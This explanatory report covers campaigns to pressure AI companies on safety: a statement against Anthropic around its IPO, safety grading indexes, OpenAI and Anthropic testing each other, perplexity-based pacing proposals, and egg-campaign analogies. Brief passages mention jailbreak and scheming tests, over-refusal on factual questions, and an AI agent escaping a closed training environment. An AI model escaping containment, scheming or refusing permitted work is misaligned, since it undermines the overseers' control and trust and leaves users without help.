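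But the range of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not all believe the same thing. Verdon presumably doesn't object to racing, and a Fields Medallist has no special knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards. Readers might reasonably give more weight to people who study AI safety or have worked at a leading developer, such as Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher. Some signatories also have a business interest. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on developers sharing the kind of open models that Anthropic does not release.

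A similar question arises about Hendrycks, who had advised xAI on safety for a token salary of one dollar and no shares, and who defended its testing against criticism from Marks and Barak in July 2025. He has no obvious financial reason to harm Anthropic, and an attack on Anthropic would not clearly help xAI, because Musk's company had been renting a data centre to Anthropic since the spring. The more serious problem is that he organised no comparable statement about xAI, which had published Grok 4's model card six weeks after the model's release, exceeded its own dishonesty limit within another week and later dropped the limit.

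He also claimed that some groups had been reluctant to criticise Anthropic because they feared losing funding or relationships. This is plausible, because a small non-profit might well hesitate to offend potential donors, research partners or future employers of its staff. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the field's work. The claim is hard to test, because groups that were afraid would be unlikely to say so, and some may have stayed silent because they disagreed with the statement.

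### The case for the statement

According to its preamble, the statement singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses this reputation for commercial and political ends, while racing like its rivals. Suppose a careful graduate refuses to work for OpenAI but accepts a job at Anthropic, and then spends five years making Claude more capable. If Anthropic is no safer, the race has gained a talented person because of its reputation who would otherwise have stayed out. On this argument, an undeserved reputation for safety is worse than none, so the best-regarded company is the right one to attack. The organisers could also expect a reputable target to draw more attention, which is why activists in other industries choose such targets.

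The share offering made the argument more urgent, because a public company answers to many more shareholders than a private one, whose founders can sacrifice profits with the agreement of a few investors. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Makes Wall Street History*, observed that Anthropic would now have to balance its mission with its shareholders' financial interests. Five people, three of them former employees, told Nolan that the company had already struggled at times to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees.

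### The case against it

The best objection to the statement is that Anthropic has no way to satisfy it. Calvin's complaints implied remedies, such as fixing the bill or restoring the promise to pause, but the statement contains no request. Anthropic could address all of Calvin's points and still be racing, and it would gain nothing from these signatories by doing so. Tyler Johnston signed even though he had warned AI campaigners about this problem, arguing that companies give in when they expect some relief. He may have concluded that Anthropic was no longer making progress worth rewarding. He may also have seen the statement as a warning to investors, recruits and politicians rather than a demand on Anthropic.

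The statement might also have won over a second group of critics, who think Anthropic is inadequate but better than its rivals. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz, who was not on the launch list, had written that a company can be better than every available alternative and still fall short of what the situation requires. He thought a person's opinion of Anthropic should depend on how hard they believe the problem is. In his view, if operational excellence and real concern for safety are enough, Anthropic has some things to fix but could succeed. If not, the outlook looks grim for every developer, and singling out Anthropic makes less sense.

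He also noted that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the current risk was low. "Not a safe AI company" could mean either that Claude is dangerous today or that Anthropic is moving recklessly towards something more dangerous, and most of the evidence in the statement concerns the second meaning.

Steven Adler, another critic missing from the launch list, was harsher, telling Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Bengio, Hinton, Coxon and Calvin were not on the list either. Their absence shows little about their views, since the organisers may not have asked them and they could have signed later, but the statement launched without the signatures of the critics of AI companies who had been most influential that year.

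The statement also poses a risk to the field. Some people who work on AI safety had already complained that the Center for AI Safety's name makes it appear to speak for the whole field, and that it therefore uses up a reputation others built. If the public finds the statement unfair, researchers who had no part in it may lose credibility. If the public accepts it, other developers may say less about safety, as Johnston had feared. Some signatories may have hoped that a harsh attack would make people more willing to listen to moderates like Calvin, a version of the radical flank effect.

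Anthropic mostly responded to its critics by restating its strategy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to prove that careful development can be profitable and to get its rivals to compete on safety. This response did not address the RSP or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had answered Calvin's nine specific points far more fully, perhaps because it is easier for a company to correct a bill than to rebut a charge of recklessness.

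### What investors did

The statement had about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the organisers. More than 100 people joined the protest at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, where Coxon spoke. Unlike the statement, the protest made a clear demand, which was to ban recursive self-improvement.

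None of this hurt the offering. Anthropic had told investors to expect a price of $70 to $78 a share, but set it at $83 on the evening of the statement. Investors had ordered almost seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), so Anthropic also increased the number it sold. It raised $81.3 billion, a world record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened the next morning at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price.

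If the organisers wanted to discourage investors, they published their statement too late. Large investors place their orders before the company sets the price, so a statement published on the day of pricing gave them little time to reconsider. The timing was much better for attracting journalists, who were already writing about Anthropic that week.

The statement also told investors little that was new. Anthropic's prospectus warned them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and CBS News covered it under the headline *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. American law requires companies to disclose such risks to people buying their shares. Buyers may accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for a large chance of profit, but Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) remarked that nobody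 had asked everyone else, who would bear the same risks without owning any shares.

Nolan reported that by 28 November the company's value had fallen back towards $1 trillion. The statement is unlikely to have caused the fall, because anyone who paid $111.50 on the first morning could already have read it.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also release no new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

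Critics had wanted Anthropic to slow down, and soon afterwards it did. The dates are consistent with the statement having influenced the decision. A run postponed by six weeks to January would originally have begun in late November or December, so Anthropic might have made the final decision after 18 November.

Amodei had proposed a slower pace well before the statement. He published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* the weekend after Coxon's resignation, and Karpf noted that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and they had started work by November. Amodei presents the new measures as the next steps in the same plan. Coxon may have influenced the plan, since his post appeared only a few days before the first essay, but Amodei may already have been writing the essay by then.

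Politics could also explain the timing. Amodei's second essay proposed five principles for a federal law, and Stanton (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress in January. A company that asks for a law against moving too fast is more persuasive if it has just slowed down itself. Amodei said the voluntary measures demonstrated Anthropic's belief in these principles. The share offering is another possible reason, because announcing a delay two weeks earlier might have lowered the price.

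OpenAI proposed limits of its own on 30 November, although no thousand-signature statement had singled it out. This is further evidence against the view that the statement about Anthropic had much influence. Both companies had spent the autumn under pressure from the public, their own staff and politicians, and this pressure better explains why they acted similarly than a statement about one of them does. The statement may still have affected how long Anthropic's delay was or how prominently the company announced it, but only Anthropic's internal records could show that.

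The six-week delay to the training run also gave the critics less than it might appear. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The legislative proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

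The announcement also did not restore the promise Anthropic had withdrawn in February. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the new steps over time. When Anthropic updated its RSP page on 2 December, the July version was still current, so the company had chosen to pause once without promising to pause again.

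## Ratings, mutual tests and rival proposals

Some critics grade or test AI companies instead of accusing them. The Future of Life Institute publishes safety grades, academics have scored companies on their promises to the White House, and OpenAI and Anthropic once tested each other's models. In late 2026 the two companies began to debate, with figures, how to limit the pace of AI development. They have not agreed on a limit, but OpenAI published a closely guarded measure of its models' progress, and twelve days later Anthropic published its own, saying it was responding in kind. There is much weaker evidence that safety grades have changed a company's behaviour.

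### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute wants its AI Safety Index to offset commercial pressure by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Max Tegmark described the first edition more gently, saying "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody", as quoted in the online forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute used public documents and a survey of the companies to gather evidence on 37 indicators, such as how a company protects whistleblowers and whether outsiders test its models. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company from A to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades to points, from 4 for an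 A to 0 for an F, and averages them.

The institute names the reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. If four reviewers gave a company a B and three gave it a D, the average would be about 2.1, a C, even though no reviewer gave it that grade.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower | F | D+ or lower |
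| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) | D (1.23) |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | Below C+ | D or lower | D or lower |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | Passed, in fourth place | F |

The scores for July 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the December grades from Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Index Scorecard Ranks Major AI Companies on Safety*, and the latest scores from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also failed in July 2026, and Mistral came last.

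Anthropic ranked first with an overall grade of C+, a result that both the company and its critics could cite in their favour. Its score had hardly changed in a year in which its models became far more capable. The reviewers objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. No company scored above a C- for existential safety.

### Has the index changed anything?

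The institute tells each company how to improve its grade. In July it advised Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal safety advisers. Tyler Johnston had complained that critics of AI companies often couldn't say exactly what they wanted, and these recommendations are more specific than most.

No company appears to have publicly credited the index with a change. Tegmark gave the main testimony that it works, telling Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He also noted that more than half the companies now answer it, after showing almost no interest at first. That suggests the companies care about their grades, but answering a survey is much easier than changing a safety policy.

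Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it and several competitors had published more detailed safety frameworks. The grades may have encouraged this, but the approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe, which the institute itself noted, are at least as good an explanation. Anthropic has not restored its promise to pause, although it delayed one training run in November.

xAI went the other way. It had published its first system card in August 2025, after rivals criticised it for having none, but its grade still fell from a D to an F within a year. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba all ignored the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Three of the four failed. Their silence may have cost them marks, or they may have had little to report. Either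 way, the index puts the least pressure on companies that don't mind a bad grade.

### Can an advocacy group be a fair examiner?

Axios pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. In one edition of its ratings, it recorded who at each company had signed an October 2025 statement that the institute had organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. A company could thus look safer by supporting a campaign run by the organisation rating it. The effect can't have been large, because the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai had signed and Z.ai still got a D or lower that December.

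Two of the reviewers had also been in disputes with companies they graded. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. Stuart Russell had testified against OpenAI that spring as Musk's paid expert. But neither a grudge nor loyalty to a donor explains the panel's ranking, since it put OpenAI second and failed Musk's company, even though he had given the institute $10 million in 2015.

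Graders are more likely to be harsh on every company. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence will give a low grade to any company trying to build it. This would lower all the grades without changing the ranking much, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades.

Mistral also objected to the ranking. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though their customers can build whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair objection on safeguards, since the developer of an open model leaves some of them to others. But Mistral had also published no safety framework, which it could have done whether its models were open or closed.

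### Scoring the promises to the White House

A group of academics avoided part of the problem by scoring companies against their own promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The academics' paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

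Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. The average was 53 per cent, and Apple, which had had the least time to meet the commitments, scored 13.

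The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking images and sound as AI-generated. That figure is misleading because many of the companies made no models that generate images or sound, and so met the requirement automatically.

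The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues thought the commitments suited the first group's business better. Another possible explanation is that the keenest companies signed first, but the kind of company seems to have mattered more than the date. Six of the seven early signers were large developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all six scored at least 66 per cent. The seventh, the startup Inflection, scored 37, below the average for the late signers.

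A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any evidence. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

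The study offers some support for the AI Safety Index, because it put the same three developers ahead of Meta without using expert opinion. But both rely heavily on published documents, so they reward companies that write a lot about safety. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the promises had changed what companies did. They recommended that companies report on their progress six months after making a promise.

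### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A competitor with access to a model can test how it behaves without relying on the developer's account. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models the other had released. Each relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests, and both published their findings on 27 August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, OpenAI gave the model the secret password "PLANETARY" and an instruction never to reveal it. A user then asked for a poem whose first letters spelled out the password. Opus 4 identified the conflict, declined to reveal the password and offered a poem that spelled "MUSHROOM" instead. Overall, the Claude models were better than OpenAI's at putting a developer's instructions before a user's.

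Anthropic's Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. On questions designed to expose invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more. In tests of scheming, where a model might deceive people to pursue a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found none seriously misaligned. But according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and some of their answers included detailed instructions for making drugs. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most of the measures tested.

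Both companies published results that favoured a competitor, which makes the reports more believable than most of what they say about each other. They were on bad terms at the time. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, because each company knew its own models better and some of the tests had originally targeted OpenAI's models.

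OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities, and that GPT-5, released early that August, was already better at resisting misuse and flattered users less. It didn't say that it had fixed anything because of the findings. GPT-5 appeared only weeks after the tests, so most of the work on those improvements must have been under way before them.

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot, but the two companies do not appear to have published a second round. Petri, a later tool listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, is free for anyone to use and automatically tests how other companies' models behave. Testers don't need a competitor's permission to examine a public model with Petri, but they would still need the competitor's help to remove safeguards.

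### A petition from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). A copy of the list saved that day by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533 of the signatures, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62.

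Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Boaz Barak, who had criticised xAI the year before, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, also signed. People with such different views could sign because they were asking for the means to slow down, and the statement left open when anyone should use them. They also asked the government to act, so no company had to go first.

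The signatures show that support for preparing a slowdown extended beyond Anthropic, but they did not commit any employer to anything. They also left open how a company that promises not to go beyond a certain point would measure where that point is.

### Measuring progress by prediction

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Models learn to predict text in pre-training.

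Suppose a model is given the start of a sentence and predicts the next three words, one at a time. It gives the words that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, the model's typical probability for a correct word. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

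Perplexity can still measure progress after models get nearly everything right on ordinary tests of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained a good guide to progress while many such tests have become obsolete. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once people could understand and monitor AI to a specified standard.

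Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which he admitted would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety, thanked him and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and agrees that OpenAI gave up something of value.

Altman and Brockman turned the idea into a proposal on 30 November. They wrote that companies should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They also disclosed that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of a closed training environment. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people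 AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to those that didn't.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He then gave three reasons why a limit on loss alone would not work.

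Kaplan's first reason was that loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary, gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's ability score |
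|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement between companies not to let loss fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second reason was that companies could cheat. A company could adjust how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same objection and point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which contains the letter, so its perplexity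 would rise, but it could still do nearly everything else.

The third reason was that a limit only on pre-training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

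Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture progress outside pre-training, so the disagreement is about how much this matters. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this with models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. If the same is true at the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Even that would delay progress much more than most safety commitments have. Larsen and colleagues also thought such a limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down.

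### Have the companies agreed on anything?

Kaplan's reply is criticism from a competitor, but it does not question OpenAI's motives, whereas Amodei's leaked memo accused Altman of lying. Kaplan used OpenAI's own figures to find a fault in its proposal and suggested correcting it by also tracking a model's ability after all its training, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Readers can judge most of this without deciding which company they trust, although they have to take Anthropic's word for the ability scores.

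Kaplan's additions would restrict more of what Anthropic and other companies do, which makes it less likely that the criticism came from a general dislike of limits. They would also make an agreement harder to reach, because companies would have to agree on four measures instead of one.

The exchange has already made public some loss figures, which developers rarely publish. Kaplan openly said that Anthropic disclosed its figures because Pachocki had disclosed OpenAI's. Kokotajlo's remark may have added some pressure, but Anthropic's stated reason and the short delay make this an unusually clear example of the race to the top, with Anthropic copying OpenAI's good practice.

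OpenAI and Anthropic agree less about the limits themselves. Both want shared measures and want people to stay in control of increasingly capable AI. Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for slowing down that the industry has discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree. By early December the two companies had not agreed on a number, a date or an inspector. An inspector may be the hardest to do without, because a company that can easily worsen its loss figure could appear to stay within any limit.

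## Pressure campaigns in animal welfare and climate politics

For about two decades, animal-welfare groups have been getting food companies to make costly promises and then checking whether the companies keep them. Their best-known demand is that a company stop buying eggs from caged hens. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have copied the method, with little success so far. Hens benefit when one food company switches to cage-free eggs, whatever its competitors do, but an AI company that pauses alone may achieve very little.

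### How a cage-free campaign works

Campaigners start by choosing a target. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of the evidence, favours targeting large companies that sell to the public, care about their reputation and have promised little on animal welfare. Campaigns also benefit when a few retailers dominate the market, because each promise then covers more eggs. McDonald's alone buys billions of eggs a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025).

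Animal welfare campaigners ask a company for one thing by a fixed date, such as using only cage-free eggs by the end of 2025. Anyone who visits a barn can see whether it has cages. Some advocates are less hopeful about the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards for chickens raised for meat, because it is harder to check and to explain to the public.

Campaigners often begin by talking to a company in private. Aaron Ross of The Humane League has said that sometimes the most radical thing to do is "put on a suit and go meet with an executive". If the company refuses, they go public with petitions, protests and shareholder resolutions. Through the Open Wing Alliance, which had 96 member groups covering 68 countries by mid-2025, they can pressure a multinational in many places at once.

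The campaign ends when the company agrees, which gives the company the relief that Johnston thought essential. The campaigners then check that it keeps its word. The Humane League publishes a "Hall of Fame" and a "Hall of Shame" of food manufacturers. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists Hershey and Campbell's among those that have switched completely to cage-free eggs. Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods missed their 2025 deadlines and removed their policies.

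### How many companies kept their promises?

Animal Charity Evaluators counted more than 2,750 cage-free commitments worldwide by September 2025, and companies had fulfilled about 1,400 of them. Coefficient Giving says over 3,400 companies have made such commitments, so the two organisations must be counting differently.

Companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the cage-free egg promises due by 2024, up from 89 per cent a year earlier, according to Sarfas in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. The figure covers 1,147 companies and comes from the Open Wing Alliance, which ran many of the campaigns.

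The promises due at the end of 2025 looked much less likely to be kept. That September, companies reported that they had fulfilled 175 of 1,116 and made some progress on another 298, but they reported nothing on the remaining 643. The supermarket chain Kroger later missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most of the businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered them.

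The share of hens living outside cages is a better measure than a count of companies, which gives a small restaurant chain as much weight as Kroger. During the campaigns, that share rose from 10 to 46 per cent in the United States and from 42 to 64 per cent in Europe.

Companies can also go back on a promise years later. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever in August 2025, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. The Humane League now accuses Unilever and five other companies of "walking away from their cage-free commitments" in *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*. Some of the six had removed deadlines from their websites without announcing it. The Humane League has started a new campaign against them.

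### Did the campaigns cause the change?

The campaigns very probably caused many of the promises. Companies promised to meet the same standard by similar deadlines, as campaigners had asked. They had little reason to choose those terms on their own, especially when the standard made an ingredient more expensive.

It is harder to say how much of the change in hens' lives the campaigns caused. Several American states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, and companies that sell there would have had to switch to cage-free eggs anyway. But the campaigns may deserve some credit for those laws, since several movement leaders think corporate promises made legislation easier to pass. Campaigners also pick companies that seem likely to give in, so their success rate doesn't show how an average company would respond.

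Animal Charity Evaluators has only moderate confidence in its favourable verdict. The evidence is mostly campaigners' and funders' own reflections, records of promises and uncertain estimates of cost-effectiveness. Most of it concerns laying hens in the United States. A stronger test would compare companies that campaigners targeted with similar companies they did not target.

### Do radicals help moderates?

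Animal-welfare groups divide the work. Compassion in World Farming cooperates closely with companies, while The Humane League is willing to embarrass them. More radical groups, such as Direct Action Everywhere, go further than either. Researchers who study the radical flank effect ask whether such groups help or hurt the moderates.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a radical faction affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and another faction of the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied. Participants supported the moderates more when the other faction used tactics such as property destruction or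 violence. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so people identified with them more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The change was small, and the study had no comparison group that had missed the news. A United Nations climate summit also took place that month, which could have made people more favourable to environmental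 groups.

Other studies found that radical tactics reduce support for a movement. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) reported six experiments in which people were less supportive of movements that blocked roads or vandalised property. In *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'*, Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) studied riots that broke out in Barcelona while a survey was under way. Support for the 15-M protest movement, which people associated with the rioters, was 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riots.

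These findings can all be true. People may dislike radicals and still think better of moderates if they can tell the two groups apart. If they can't, the whole movement may suffer, as companies do when they share a reputation. None of the studies measured whether a company changed its policy.

In 2023, Johnston observed that groups such as PauseAI made radical demands but protested politely. The results of Simpson and colleagues suggest that such a group would do little to help moderate groups, because the effect depends on tactics. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Such attacks are wrong whatever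 their effect on opinion, and they can discredit peaceful campaigners who had nothing to do with them.

### From eggs to AI

Jamie Harris, who had studied the history of several social movements, argued in 2023 that people working on AI safety should learn from the egg campaigns. Harris thought similar pressure had worked elsewhere. For example, opponents of the death penalty had disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs, and campaigners had probably hastened Starbucks' move into Fair Trade coffee.

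AI safety already had expert research groups and a few protest groups that wanted to stop AI development. Harris saw a gap between them for non-profits with permanent staff who would press particular companies for particular changes, politely at first and publicly if necessary. Public pressure might not always be needed. Harris recalled that The Humane League's British branch had won about 50 promises in its first year with one employee, mostly by asking. Harris also suggested that AI safety donors pay animal-welfare groups to lend the movement experienced campaigners.

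Johnston had just left The Humane League to try something like this. He launched The Midas Project in 2024, and its first major campaign targeted Cognition, a startup valued at $2 billion. Cognition makes Devin, an AI agent that writes and runs software by itself. According to The Midas Project, Cognition had published no safety policy and had not answered the group's emails. The campaign asked Cognition to publish a policy for testing its product's risks, as most leading AI companies had done.

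A reader of the announcement objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, whereas the worst dangers would come from the developers of those models. Johnston largely agreed, but wanted to start with a company small enough that it could not ignore the campaign. He said animal-welfare groups had grown the same way, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's.

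Cognition responded only by publishing an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a product. Johnston had wanted to know how the company tested its product for danger. In a later fundraising appeal, The Midas Project admitted that it did not have "a strong track record of success on our key goals". It had spent less than $25,000, and Johnston thought such campaigns might have to reach a certain size before companies took them seriously. That is possible, but one partial concession is very weak evidence that the method works on AI companies. The Midas Project had more influence later as a watchdog investigating OpenAI.

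### A pause if everyone else pauses

In 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race went further, demanding that the head of every major AI company promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major developer credibly did the same. Independent auditors would check that they had all stopped.

A promise to pause only if competitors do too is meant to solve a problem of trust. Suppose three companies would each pause if the other two did. If none of them says so, each may assume the others would carry on, and all three will keep racing. Public promises from all three would show that an agreement was possible, without any company having to stop first.

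Stop The AI Race (2026) said it had made this request to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in September 2025, and that he had since said he was open to the idea. It concluded that "public pressure works". But Hassabis had shown some sympathy for slowing down before, so he may already have held this view. In February 2026, marchers in London asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to follow his example, according to PauseAI (2026).

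The first San Francisco march passed the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, its organiser, Trazzi (2026), presented it as a response to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. Transformer put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. A second march on 11 July drew a crowd in the low hundreds, according to Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. Sloan joined because the protest had a clear objective that companies could conceivably meet. According to Transformer, such hedged demands could attract only a limited number of people, and worries about jobs, children and surveillance would attract more.

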